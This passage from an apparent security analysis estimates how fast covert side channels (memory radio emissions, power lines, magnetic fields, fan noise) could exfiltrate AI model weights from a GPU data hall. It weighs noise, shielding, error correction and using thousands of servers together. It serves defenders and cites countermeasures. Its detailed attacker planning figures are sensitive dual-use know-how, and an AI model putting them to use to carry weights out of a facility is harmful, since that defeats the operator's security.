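| BitWhisper | 2015 | Processor (heat) | 0.002 | 0.4 m | 57 million years |
| Fansmitter | 2016 | Cooling fans | 0.25 | 8 m | 507,000 years |
| SPECTER | 2026 | USB port power | 1 | Line of sight | 127,000 years |
| MAGNETO | 2018 | Processor (magnetic) | 5 | 3 cm | 25,400 years |
| EMLoRa | 2021 | Memory | 14 | Over 100 m | 9,060 years |
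| ODINI | 2018 | Processor (magnetic) | 40 | 1.5 m | 3,170 years |
| MagWhisper | 2026 | GPU power line | 133 | 0.35 m | 954 years |
| AirHopper | 2014 | Video cable | 480 | 22 m | 264 years |
| USBee | 2016 | USB data lines | 640 | 1 m | 198 years |
| GSMem | 2015 | Memory | 1,000 | 5.5 m | 127 years |
| PowerHammer | 2018 | Power draw | 1,000 | Outlet line | 127 years |
| COVID-bit | 2022 | Power supply | 1,000 | 2 m | 127 years |
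| RAMBO | 2024 | Memory | 1,000 | 3 m | 127 years |
| Hard-drive light | 2017 | Indicator light | 4,000 | 20 m | 32 years |
| TEMPEST-LoRa | 2025 | Video cable | 21,000 | 40 m | 6 years |

Few independent groups have checked these numbers. Guri is an author of the papers on 11 of the 14 earlier channels that the BitJabber researchers listed in 2020. When those researchers rebuilt one of the 11, GSMem, they mostly got worse results than his group had. Yu, Fu and colleagues argue that most work on memory emissions assumes an ideal radio environment and a stationary transmitter and receiver, which makes the attacks less convincing. Both points suggest that real rates would be lower than the table's. However, a better-funded group might have faster channels that it has not published.

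### BitJabber

Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos presented *BitJabber* at an IEEE hardware security symposium in December 2020. Like GSMem, the channel uses radio emissions from a computer's DRAM (its main memory), but it isolates a much cleaner signal. The transmitting program needs no administrator rights. Sun and colleagues listed no faster channel in their 2025 comparison of electromagnetic channels.

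The researchers tested two Dell office desktops, an Optiplex 3020 and an Optiplex 990, each with two 4 GB modules of DDR3 memory, already an old type in 2020. The receiver was a directional antenna and an inexpensive software-defined radio. They ran the tests in an ordinary office, with background signals from radio stations, phone masts and other electronics.

In the first test, the antenna was close to the computer, at the spot where the signal was strongest, to find the channel's maximum performance. The channel sent 100,000 symbols (separate signal states) per second, which gave 100 kilobits per second at one bit per symbol and 300 at three bits per symbol. The 300 kilobits per second is therefore a raw rate, before any allowance for redundancy.

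In the second test, the computer stood 50 cm from a concrete wall 15 cm thick, and the receiver was in the next room. This test used only the slower mode, which sends one bit per symbol.

| Test | Raw rate | Errors, Optiplex 3020 | Errors, Optiplex 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna beside the computer | 100 kbit/s | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Antenna beside the computer | 200 kbit/s | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Antenna beside the computer | 300 kbit/s | 0.94% | 0.1% |
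| Through the wall | 100 kbit/s | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The second test is less impressive than the wall makes it sound. In their 2022 follow-up, Zhan and colleagues found that the office wall barely weakened the signal, and they got similar results over the same distance without a wall. The test showed that BitJabber can carry 100 kilobits per second over roughly a metre, and that an ordinary wall offers little protection at that distance.

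Distance limits the channel. In the first study, the signal was usable up to about 3 m from computers in metal cases, and more than 8 m if a tempered-glass panel replaced one side of the case. The follow-up added a newer desktop with DDR4 memory and a case made partly of plastic. The researchers found no usable signal from the two Dell machines beyond 4 m, wherever they put the antenna. They still received 1 kilobit per second from the DDR4 machine at 6 m, with about 0.1% errors, and the room was too small to test farther. At 100 kilobits per second, the same machine's signal was noisy enough to cause errors at 3.5 m. Finding a good antenna position also became harder with distance, because a computer radiates more strongly in some directions than others.

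The follow-up also traced the causes of errors. Some came from a weak signal, and others came from the transmitting computer itself. The speed of its memory operations sometimes shifted briefly, which spoiled many bits in a row, and the program sometimes got processor time too late and sent the wrong symbol. The researchers suspect that the speed shifts are worse when other programs use the memory heavily. A stronger transmitter will not fix errors caused by the computer. The DDR4 machine had the strongest signal but also the highest error rate at close range.

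Several things that matter for weight theft were outside the tests:

- **Servers.** Zhan and colleagues state that servers emit signals as strong as those of desktops, but their three test machines were all desktops with two memory modules each.
- **Busy machines.** They ran the tests on relatively idle computers.
- **The fast mode at a distance.** They measured 300 kilobits per second only with the antenna close to the computer, and all their distance and wall tests used one bit per symbol.
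- **Long transfers.** At 100 kilobits per second, a single second of transmission is enough to measure an error rate of 0.26%. Neither paper reports a run of hours or days.

Rates above 300 kilobits per second may be possible. The researchers stopped at 100,000 symbols per second and three bits per symbol because errors would have risen sharply beyond that on their equipment, and they expect better receivers and faster computers to allow more. The signal spread over nearly all of the 25 MHz band their receiver covered. If signal and noise were equally strong throughout that band, the Shannon–Hartley limit would be 25 megabits per second. The real signal is much less evenly spread, so this figure is not a forecast, but it leaves room for improvement.

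For planning, the attacker's demonstrated best case is 300 kilobits per second, with a receiver practically touching the machine. A rate of 100 kilobits per second has been demonstrated with the receiver about a metre away. Beyond a few metres, the evidence supports about 1 kilobit per second, the same as for most other radio channels.

### Transfer times for one transmitter

The table shows how long each of the five payloads for a one-trillion-parameter model would take to send at each of these three rates. The times assume one computer transmitting day and night, with no data lost to errors.

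| Payload | 1 kbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 300 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 507 years | 5.1 years | 617 days |
| 1 TB (8 bits) | 254 years | 2.5 years | 309 days |
| 500 GB (4 bits) | 127 years | 463 days | 154 days |
| 144 GB (1.15 bits) | 36 years | 133 days | 44 days |
| 12.5 GB (0.1 bits, speculative) | 3.2 years | 12 days | 4 days |

A single transmitter running at 1 kilobit per second is too slow to steal a trillion-parameter model. It would take more than three years to send even the speculative payload, and about 36 years to send the 143 GB that DeepSeek V4 Flash occupies at 4 bits per parameter.

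At BitJabber's rates, the central case of 500 GB would take 15 months to send through the wall and five months at close range. States have run longer spying operations, so the times in the table alone do not rule out either transfer. If the receiver is present only during a 40-hour working week, the close-range transfer would take about 21 months.

The 144 GB row is based on only one test with a small model, but it deserves attention because V4 Flash is almost the same size at 4 bits per parameter and needs no repair. Stealing a model that size would take about 44 days at 300 kilobits per second and 132 days at 100. Stealing the largest open model, Kimi K3, which is 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, would take about 14 months at the faster rate and 3.5 years at the slower one.

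### What errors cost

The times above leave out error correction, which a thief would need. A 1% error rate would leave 40 billion wrong bits in a 500 GB file. If the weights are stored at 4 bits each, almost 4% of them would contain a wrong bit, and a wrong leading bit can turn a small number into a large one. A compressed file is more fragile because one wrong bit can garble the rest of its block.

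The minimum redundancy quoted earlier for a 1% error rate comes from a formula that works for any error rate. If the channel flips each bit at random with probability p, the share of the raw rate that remains usable is

usable share = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

H(p) measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit is wrong, and the sender has to use that fraction of the transmission to resolve that uncertainty. At an error rate of 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.066, and the second is 0.99 × 0.0145, or 0.014. They add up to 0.081, so about 8% of the capacity is lost.

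| Error rate | Usable share | Transfer time multiplied by | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.01 | BitJabber, 300 kbit/s, better machine |
| 0.5% | 95.5% | 1.05 | BitJabber, 100 kbit/s through the wall |
| 1% | 91.9% | 1.09 | Close to BitJabber, 300 kbit/s, worse machine |
| 4% | 75.8% | 1.32 | RAMBO at 3 m |
| 20% | 27.8% | 3.6 | MAGNETO, 5 bits/s at 5 cm |
| 30% | 11.9% | 8.4 | ODINI |
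| 38% | 4.2% | 24 | GSMem through the wall |

The correction is small for BitJabber. On the worse machine, the usable rate at close range falls from 300 to about 277 kilobits per second, which raises the transfer time for 500 GB from 154 to 167 days. Through the wall, the transfer time rises from 463 to 485 days. The correction changes the conclusion for GSMem, because its rate through a wall falls from 1,000 raw bits per second to 42 usable ones.

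The formula assumes that errors are independent, but BitJabber's are sometimes not, because a shift in memory speed corrupts a whole run of bits. A sender can handle such runs by spreading the redundancy over long blocks, which adds delay but little extra data. Losing synchronization is worse, because the receiver loses everything until it resynchronizes. Most of these channels are also one-way, so the sender cannot find out which blocks failed and has to include enough redundancy for the worst stretches from the start. Real overheads will therefore be higher than the table's, although for a clean channel the difference should be days or weeks in a transfer of months.

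Error correction also changes which speed an attacker would choose. A large file transfers fastest at the setting with the highest product of raw rate and the share of bits that remain usable after correction. That setting is often faster and noisier than the one researchers often recommend, which is the fastest at which errors are rare. At 3 m, RAMBO is nearly error-free at 200 bits per second, but at 1,000 bits per second, with 4% errors, it could deliver about 758 useful bits per second, almost four times as many. At 5 cm, MAGNETO yields about 1.4 useful bits per second when run at 5 bits per second with 20% errors, compared with 1 at the slower, error-free setting. A defender who uses only a paper's error-free rate will overestimate the transfer time.

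## Noise, distance and shielding in a GPU hall

Researchers measured most of the rates in the previous section in offices and laboratories, with a few computers and a receiver in the same room or the next one. A GPU hall, the room that holds a data center's racks of AI accelerators, is noisier, and an outsider usually has to stay farther away, perhaps behind metal. All of this acts on the transfer time through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Because decibels are logarithms, the effects simply add up:

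SNR in the hall = SNR in the test − loss over the extra distance − loss in the shielding − extra noise + gain from a better antenna

Putting the result into the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate the channel could reach in the hall. Few papers report the SNR at which they measured their best rate, so the first term often has to be guessed.

### Distance

In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so it drops by 20 dB with every tenfold increase in distance and by 40 dB between 1 m and 100 m.

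The times in the table below are illustrative calculations for the 500 GB payload. They assume a signal in a 50 kHz band with an SNR of 20 dB at 1 m, which gives a capacity of about 333 kilobits per second at that distance, close to BitJabber's best demonstrated rate.

| Total loss | SNR | Capacity | Time for 500 GB | One way to lose that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 20 dB | 333 kbit/s | 139 days | None: the receiver is at 1 m |
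| 20 dB | 0 dB | 50 kbit/s | 2.5 years | Receiver at 10 m |
| 40 dB | −20 dB | 0.7 kbit/s | 177 years | Receiver at 100 m |
| 60 dB | −40 dB | 7 bits/s | 17,600 years | Receiver at 100 m and 20 dB more noise |
| 100 dB | −80 dB | 0.0007 bits/s | 176 million years | Receiver at 1 m, outside a very good enclosure |

Once the signal is well below the noise, every further 20 dB cuts the rate a hundredfold.

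A band wider than 50 kHz would carry more data close to the machine, but almost no more at 100 m. At 1 m, the same signal power spread over 25 MHz would have a capacity of several megabits per second. At 100 m, the extra noise that a wider band lets in cancels nearly all the gain. MIRI notes that when the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity depends only on the total signal power and the noise power per hertz. Beyond about 7.5 m, no choice of band could carry the 127 kilobits per second that a one-year transfer needs with the power assumed here.

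In Guri's RAMBO tests, the SNR fell by 30 dB between 0.5 m and 7 m, while the square law predicts 23 dB for open space. Metal racks block some paths and reflect signals along others, so the loss in a hall could be larger or smaller than the square law predicts. A directional antenna with 20 dB of gain lets an attacker receive data at the same rate from ten times farther away.

The relevant distance is from the rack to the nearest place where an outsider could keep a receiver for months, and it differs from site to site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta site with five buildings of about 30 MW each and four data halls in each building. At a site like that, other halls, corridors and outside walls may lie between a given rack and the fence. US government guidance does not yet help estimate this distance. *AI Data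 Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, leaves the site perimeter, the building and the power and cooling systems to a separate project.

An attacker with a helper inside can get much closer. A device that a contractor leaves in the hall could be 1 m from a server, where the top row of the table applies, subject to the hall's noise. The cases with and without a helper are worth calculating separately because the answers differ by a factor of several hundred.

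### Sound

Published noise levels for data centers vary by at least 22 dB, a factor of about 160 in sound power. TechRepublic's *Data centers may be hazardous to your hearing* gives 70 to 79 dB(A) for one data center. Data Center Knowledge gives an average of 92 dB(A) for server rooms, but the figure comes from Sensear, which sells noise-reduction equipment.

The "(A)" means that the meter weights frequencies roughly as the human ear does. It discounts low tones heavily, by about 19 dB at 100 Hz, and normally leaves out ultrasound. A dB(A) figure is therefore a poor measure of the noise a particular acoustic channel would face, though it shows that the hall is far louder than an office.

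Suppose researchers tested a fan channel in an office at 45 dB(A), and an attacker uses it in a hall at 75 dB(A). With 30 dB more noise, the receiver must be about 32 times closer to get the same SNR. Fansmitter's range of 8 m would shrink to 25 cm.

One server's fans are also hard to pick out among thousands. Upsite's *server acoustical noise versus inlet temperature* uses a rule from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, that a 20% increase in fan speed makes a server about 4 dB louder. If one of a thousand equally loud servers speeds up its fans this much, the total sound level rises by less than 0.01 dB. A receiver could listen for the pitch of that server's fans, but the fans of identical servers tend to have similar pitches.

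Liquid cooling should make halls quieter. Data Center Knowledge states that air-cooled equipment is typically louder, but gives no measurement. Less noise would not help a fan channel much, because liquid cooling also removes the fans that transmit the signal. Some fans can remain, however. Meta's site has no building-wide liquid cooling, so Ardestani and colleagues pair each rack of liquid-cooled GPUs with two more racks that pass the heat to the air. The fans in those racks presumably respond to the heat of the whole GPU rack rather than that of one server.

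A quieter hall would help channels that use hard drives or power supplies. The fastest of these, at 50 bits per second, would still take about 2,500 years to send 500 GB. Acoustic channels that use stock hardware are too slow to steal model weights even in a silent room.

### Radio noise from identical machines

Computer memory radiates near its clock frequency, which depends on the memory's speed rating. MIRI gives 800 MHz and 667 MHz for the two types of memory in the first BitJabber tests. An operator who buys thousands of identical servers has thousands of sources in the same band. Meta's site has 83,000 GPUs, with one processor per GPU, and each processor has its own memory.

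If N machines radiate with equal power from equal distances, their combined noise power is N times that of one machine, which is 30 dB more for a thousand machines. Moving a distant receiver closer to the building does not help much, because the signal and the noise from neighboring machines grow together.

This rough estimate of the effect of neighboring GPUs assumes that the signal is as strong as one neighbor's ordinary emissions and that both spread evenly over the 25 MHz band in which Zhan and colleagues received BitJabber. With a thousand neighbors, the capacity is about 36 kilobits per second, and transferring 500 GB takes 3.5 years. With 16,600 neighbors, a fifth of the GPUs at Meta's site, the capacity is about 2.2 kilobits per second, and the transfer takes 58 years.

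This estimate could be too high or too low. A deliberate signal may be stronger and more regular than ordinary memory traffic, which would help the attacker. A directional antenna or a receiver beside the rack would also help, since both reduce the number of neighbors that interfere. But the capacity is an upper limit, and BitJabber fell far short of it even with one quiet machine.

GPU servers also differ from the tested desktops in their memory. Guo and Tomlinson explain that accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the chip, while ordinary memory modules connect to the processor. Shorter wires usually radiate less, so high-bandwidth memory may be a weaker transmitter. The channel remains because the processors still have ordinary memory outside the package or close to it.

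### Power swings during training

Distance hardly matters on the power line. *PowerHammer* cites a loss of about 10 dB per kilometer on indoor wiring at the frequencies used. Noise limits the channel, and a large training job produces a lot of it.

In each training step, all the GPUs compute and then exchange results, and their power draw drops during the exchange. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 GPU sheds 80% of its power within milliseconds, and that a job on 50,000 GPUs might go from 35 MW to 7 MW. These drops happen every few seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) reports that the swings keep getting larger.

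A sender that switches one of those 50,000 GPUs on and off changes the job's power draw by 560 W, while the other GPUs change it by 28 MW. A receiver at the point where the job's power enters the site would measure both swings together. Signal power is proportional to the square of the swing, so the SNR is about −94 dB if both swings occupy the same frequencies. The capacity in a 100 Hz band is then about one bit every 200 days.

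Noise only hides signals in its own frequency band. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), power swings measured during training have most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz. PowerHammer works between 5 and 24 kHz, more than a thousand times higher, so a receiver could filter out the large swings and keep the signal.

A power-line signal would still face faster variations in the hall's power draw. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes oscillations lasting from seconds down to milliseconds even when a job runs steadily, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions variations shorter than a millisecond within each phase of training. These reach the frequencies that power-line channels use, but neither paper gives their strength there, so the amount of masking in the kilohertz range remains a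 guess. An estimate for a real site should be checked by measuring it.

Even without a training job, PowerHammer was slower on a server than its headline rate suggests. The 1,000 bits per second came from a desktop computer. At high frequencies the server's signal was 15 dB weaker than the desktop's, and its errors rose quickly with speed:

| Rate from the server | Errors | Useful rate after ideal error correction |
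|---|---|---|
| 100 bits/s | 0% | 100 bits/s |
| 200 bits/s | 0.96% | 184 bits/s |
| 333 bits/s | 4.8% | 240 bits/s |
| 500 bits/s | 26% | 87 bits/s |

At the best useful rate, 500 GB would take about 530 years, compared with 127 years at the desktop's rate. Heavy computation on the sending machine also added a lot of noise and sharply raised the error rate, which matters here because GPU servers are seldom idle.

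All these server tests used a sensor on the line that feeds the computer. The slower test at the main electrical panel used the desktop and had 4.2% errors at its top rate. That panel also fed a few other desktops, network switches, lights and a television in the researchers' laboratory. Meta's power system has several levels above the rack, from panels that carry up to 197.5 kW each to main switchboards that carry about 3 MW. A sensor at either of these levels would pick up far more machines than that laboratory had.

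Equipment designed to protect generators and the power grid may weaken the signal further by smoothing changes in a rack's power draw. Jensen and colleagues built a unit that sits between a rack and the building's power system. Its filter smooths fast changes, and its battery spreads slower ones over tens of seconds. NVIDIA's GB300 racks have capacitors that absorb changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds.

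### Shielding

A sheet of metal weakens a radio wave by a fixed proportion for every unit of thickness. The skin depth is the thickness over which the wave's strength falls to about 37%, a loss of roughly 9 dB. At 800 MHz, MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometers, so 1 mm of steel is about 140 skin depths thick and would in theory absorb more than 1,200 dB.

Real enclosures shield far less than their steel walls alone would, because the signal escapes through door seams, vents and cable openings. MIRI reports tests in which some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weakened signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. In open space, moving the receiver from 1 m to 100 km away would cause the same loss. With 100 dB of shielding, the illustrative channel would take 176 million years to transmit 500 GB.

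A 100 dB enclosure is hard to build around AI racks because they need large flows of air or coolant, thick power cables and many optical fibers. MIRI therefore proposes combining jamming with simpler enclosures whose openings turn at least two right angles. It estimates that each right-angle turn weakens an ultrasonic signal by another 15 to 25 dB and that a single metal panel weakens it by about 88 dB, so a radio enclosure also blocks most airborne sound.

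Doors may matter more than the quality of the panels. If technicians leave the enclosure open 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day, a receiver at 1 m gets an average of 3.3 kilobits per second, over four million times more than through the closed enclosure. The transfer would still take too long, at 38 years, but the 100 dB figure applies only while the door is closed. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians will need to open the doors often.

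Power cables also have to pass through the wall. MIRI notes that commercial filters built to contain leaks typically still pass signals in the kilohertz range. A 10 kHz band with a 20 dB signal-to-noise ratio has a capacity of about 67 kilobits per second, as calculated earlier, so one cable could carry 500 GB in 1.9 years. No test on unmodified hardware has come near that rate over a power line. MIRI proposes adding noise to the cable, which it expects to cut the capacity to tens of bits per second.

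Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal itself. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency, so a wall that is many skin depths thick at 800 MHz may be less than one thick at 50 Hz. MIRI cites measurements by Guo and Sun (2019) in which fields below 200 Hz passed through 1 cm of copper almost evenly, and by 100 kHz nothing got through.

The low frequency that lets the signal through also limits its data rate. A signal that filled the whole band up to 200 Hz at an SNR of 20 dB could carry at most about 1,330 bits per second, so sending 500 GB would take at least 95 years. Raising the signal power a hundredfold would only halve the time. Thinner walls pass somewhat higher frequencies, but even purpose-built coils have reached only 100 bits per second through 1 mm of aluminum, at 2 kHz.

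Magnetic fields also fade much faster than radio waves. Near a small source, signal power falls with the sixth power of distance, or 60 dB for every tenfold increase. *ODINI* gives a capacity limit of 30 bits per second at 1.5 m, which would drop to about one bit every seven and a half hours at 15 m. An attacker who relies on magnetic fields to get through a shield therefore needs a receiver right beside the shield.

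### A test on an enterprise server rack

A limited search found no published test of a covert channel on rack-mounted GPU servers or in a working data hall. Xiao and colleagues used consumer graphics cards. *PIXHELL* (2025) lists an earlier channel, GPU-FAN, that uses GPU fan noise, but liquid-cooled accelerators have no fans of their own.

*Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2026), from Southern Methodist University, reports the closest test. The test used a custom-built enterprise rack with several servers and no outside network connection. A virtual machine on one server sent data by switching between idle and full processor load. The receiver was a sensor in a nearby wall outlet on the same circuit breaker, connected to an oscilloscope and a laptop.

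The power line showed a peak between 30 and 35 kHz when the virtual machine was idle, and the peak disappeared under full load. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the cooling fans in the power supplies cause this by changing speed, but did not confirm it. At 1 bit per second, they could read the two states by eye on a chart. They also tried three load levels, to carry more data per symbol, but could not clearly separate them.

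The paper also gives a theoretical maximum of 7.63 bits per second, which is generous because it counts every reading the analysis produces, even though each covers 1.3 seconds of signal and shares 90% of it with the next. Independent readings would arrive less than once per second. The paper acknowledges that nobody has checked whether the rack can switch states fast enough to reach 7.63 bits per second. Faster analysis settings produce up to 488 readings per second, but across the simulated noise levels they told the two states apart barely better than chance.

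At 1 bit per second, 500 GB would take about 127,000 years, and at 7.63 bits per second about 16,600 years.

The test's main weakness is that its noise was mostly simulated. Wolf and colleagues collected their data with little else running, then added simulated random noise. With that noise, the receiver identified more than 95% of the states correctly at an SNR of −8 dB and did no better than guessing by about −30 dB. The simulated noise was spread evenly over all frequencies, unlike the swings and oscillations of a training job. They also made a few recordings with real background activity, but too few to evaluate. In a GPU hall, an outlet on the same circuit would most likely be inside the hall.

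The result still supports the assumption, which defenders might otherwise doubt, that a program confined to a virtual machine, with no control over the physical server, could signal through a whole rack's power supply. The test cannot establish a rate for a busy hall, where it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 bit per second.

### Noise and the defender's sensors

Noise that slows the attacker's receiver also makes it harder for the operator to notice a transmission. PowerHammer suggests monitoring power lines for hidden signals, but warns that detection in a noisy spectrum is difficult and may be unreliable. The attacker also knows what pattern to expect and can average the signal over a long time, while the defender has to look for an unknown pattern among the emissions of thousands of legitimate machines.

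In a 25 MHz band, a channel could in principle carry the 127 kilobits per second needed for a one-year transfer even with a signal about 280 times weaker than the noise. Seeing nothing unusual on a spectrum analyzer therefore does not rule out a transfer.

The defender can place sensors close to the rack. A sensor 1 m away receives a signal 40 dB stronger than a receiver 100 m away does, and a sensor inside an enclosure with the rack also avoids the enclosure's attenuation. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker's receiver is also inside the hall.

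The operator can also add its own noise. MIRI proposes jammers whose exact output the operator can subtract from its own sensor readings, and cites a demonstration in ordinary radios that removed 39 dB of such noise. The attacker can't predict the jamming, so can't subtract it. The operator can't subtract the hall's natural noise either, because nobody can switch off or precisely predict thousands of working servers. As a defense, natural noise therefore has the drawback of also hiding signals from the operator's sensors, while distance and shielding weaken only the signal the attacker receives.

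## Using thousands of servers as transmitters

The transfer times so far assume that one machine does all the sending. A data center has thousands of machines, and a file of weights is easy to split. Each server could send a different piece, with a short label so that the receiver can put the pieces back in order. If the servers' rates added up, even slow channels could together carry a frontier model.

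The number of channels a thief needs is the required bit rate divided by the rate of one channel. Moving 1 TB in 30 days means 8 × 10^12 bits in 2.59 × 10^6 seconds, or about 3.1 megabits per second. That takes about 3,100 channels at 1 kilobit per second, or 31 at 100 kilobits per second. The table shows the results for all five payloads, rounded up.

| Payload | Channels for 30 days, at 1 kbit/s | At 100 kbit/s | Channels for one year, at 1 kbit/s | At 100 kbit/s |
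|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 6,173 | 62 | 508 | 6 |
| 1 TB | 3,087 | 31 | 254 | 3 |
| 500 GB | 1,544 | 16 | 127 | 2 |
| 144 GB | 445 | 5 | 37 | 1 |
| 12.5 GB | 39 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Meta's site has 83,000 processors, about 27 times as many as the 1 TB case needs if each sends 1 kilobit per second. The limiting factor is how many separate channels those machines can form.

### When the rates add

The rates add only if the receiver can separate each signal from the others, and it can do that by frequency or by place.

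*PIXHELL Attack* (2024) uses LCD screens as sound sources and separates their signals by frequency. Four screens transmitted at once, each near its own frequency between 6 and 15.5 kHz, and one receiver picked up all four. The paper concludes that n screens multiply the rate by n, but it supports this with a plot of the four signals rather than a measured combined rate. Each screen carried at most 20 bits per second in its tests.

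The same paper also splits one screen into n strips, each with its own frequency, which makes the signal in each strip n times weaker. Dividing a band among more signals adds no power. Four screens outperform four strips because they emit four times as much sound.

Servers using BitJabber, the fastest channel on stock hardware, would be hard to separate by frequency. BitJabber's signal filled nearly all of the 25 MHz that its receiver covered, so the signals from two servers would overlap. A thief would have to put a receiver close to each server to tell them apart.

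Magnetic channels depend even more on where the sensor is placed. *ODINI* reached 10 to 40 bits per second only with the sensor 5 to 20 cm from the computer, and 1 bit per second at up to a metre. At MagWhisper's 133 bits per second, moving 1 TB in 30 days would take about 23,200 sensors, each within 35 cm of its own graphics card.

BitJabber at 100 kilobits per second would need 31 receivers, each about a metre from its server. The servers' signals would interfere with each other somewhat. In the 50 kHz illustration from the previous section, a server 1 m away could send up to 333 kilobits per second. If one other server transmits from 2 m away, its signal arrives a quarter as strong as the wanted one, and the limit falls to about 114 kilobits per second. With two such neighbors it falls to about 78. Each added pair of transmitter and receiver still raises the total rate, but by less than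 the single-machine rate.

Each power cable is a separate channel. MIRI adds up the capacity of the 64 cables that feed a block of eight GPU racks. It assumes a 10 kHz band on each cable and an SNR between 0 and 20 dB, and gets 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. At the upper figure, sending 1 TB would take about 22 days. That capacity is a limit for any sender, including one with purpose-built hardware. If each cable carried the 1 kilobit per second that PowerHammer got from a desktop, the 64 cables would take four years. At the best useful rate from PowerHammer's server tests, they would take over 16 years.

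Those figures also assume a sensor on every cable. A thief who measures at a panel where all 64 cables meet gets one mixed signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB per cable, this lowers the limit from 4.3 megabits per second to about 126 kilobits per second, because the 64 signals share a band.

### One distant receiver

The same thing happens to radio signals from many servers when one antenna receives them from outside the building. *Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, a chapter of a textbook on wireless communication, gives the limit. If N transmitters share a band of width B and each arrives with the same SNR, their combined rate is at most

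C = B × log2(1 + N × SNR)

The receiver gets the sum of all the signals, so N servers can do no better than one server with N times the power. Extra power brings diminishing returns, so extra servers do too.

In the 50 kHz illustration, each server reaches a receiver 100 m away at −20 dB.

| Servers transmitting | Combined limit | Limit per server | Combined limit with a simple receiver | Time for 1 TB at the combined limit |
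|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 kbit/s | 718 bits/s | 0.7 kbit/s | 353 years |
| 10 | 6.9 kbit/s | 688 bits/s | 6.6 kbit/s | 37 years |
| 100 | 50 kbit/s | 500 bits/s | 36 kbit/s | 5.1 years |
| 1,000 | 173 kbit/s | 173 bits/s | 66 kbit/s | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 333 kbit/s | 33 bits/s | 71 kbit/s | 278 days |
| 83,000 | 485 kbit/s | 6 bits/s | 72 kbit/s | 191 days |

With up to a few dozen servers, the total rate is nearly the sum of their individual rates. At 100 servers, the combined signal is as strong as the noise, and beyond that each tenfold increase in servers raises the total by a smaller factor. Going from 100 to 1,000 servers more than triples the total, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 less than doubles it, from 173 to 333 kilobits per second. *Capacity of wireless channels*, from the same textbook, explains why. Doubling the power doubles the capacity while the signal is weak,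 but adds only one bit per second for each hertz of the band once the signal is strong.

The simple receiver in the fourth column decodes each signal separately and treats the others as noise. Each new server adds interference as well as data, so the total rate levels off at 1.44 bits per second per hertz, or 72 kilobits per second here. At that rate, sending 1 TB takes three and a half years, no matter how many servers transmit.

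Going beyond that requires either a receiver that decodes one signal, subtracts it and moves on to the next, or a separate slice of the band for each server. With 10,000 servers, each slice would be 5 Hz wide. At 800 MHz, staying inside a slice would require a clock accurate to a few parts per billion, while ordinary computer clocks are typically off by several parts per million.

The servers' signals would also reach the antenna at different strengths. In the textbook's example, one signal arrives at 0 dB and another at 20 dB. The weaker one can carry 1 bit per second per hertz if the receiver subtracts the stronger one first, but only 0.014 if the receiver treats the stronger one as noise. In a long hall, signals from racks near the antenna would drown out those from racks at the far end in the same way.

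#### What the width of the band changes

The limit depends heavily on the bandwidth B, and 50 kHz is only an illustration. Dividing the required rate by B gives the bits per second that each hertz must carry, which determines the total SNR the transmitters must produce together.

| Shared band | Total SNR for 1 TB in 30 days | Total SNR for 500 GB in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz (magnetic fields through thick metal) | over 46,000 dB | about 1,900 dB |
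| 19 kHz (the power-line band in PowerHammer) | about 490 dB | 20 dB |
| 50 kHz (the illustration) | about 186 dB | 7 dB |
| 25 MHz (the band in the BitJabber tests) | −10 dB | −25 dB |

Using ten times as many servers raises the SNR by 10 dB, so all 83,000 processors at Meta's site would raise it by 49 dB over a single processor. No feasible number of servers could supply the hundreds of dB that magnetic fields and power lines would require. A defender can therefore rule out a 30-day transfer of 1 TB over either channel to one shared receiver. The same is true of audible sound, which has a band of about 20 kHz.

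The slower transfer in the last column is easier. In the 50 kHz illustration, 480 servers at −20 dB each would in theory be enough to move 500 GB in a year. A wider band is a greater concern. It made almost no difference for a single distant server, because the extra noise cancelled the gain, but it makes a large difference with thousands of servers. In the illustration, 10,000 servers using a 25 MHz band would have a combined limit of 6.6 megabits per second, at which 1 TB would take 14 days.

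The shared-band limit therefore does not rule out theft by radio, and the defender has to rely on limiting the total power that reaches the receiver. At any bandwidth, the combined rate in bits per second cannot exceed 1.44 times the total signal power divided by the noise power per hertz. If the noise at the receiver is 20 dB higher than in the illustration, 10,000 servers can send only about 72 kilobits per second in total, even in the wide band, and 1 TB takes three and a half years. Behind an enclosure that weakens signals by 100 dB, 10,000 servers could send 7 bits per second in total even if the receiver were 1 m from every server, and 1 TB would take about 35,000 years.

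When most of the noise comes from other servers, the maximum data rate depends on the share of servers that transmit. In the earlier estimate for Meta's site, there were 16,600 servers in one band, and each covert signal was as strong as one server's ordinary emissions. If a tenth of those servers transmitted, together they could send at most about 3.8 megabits per second, or 1 TB in 24 days.

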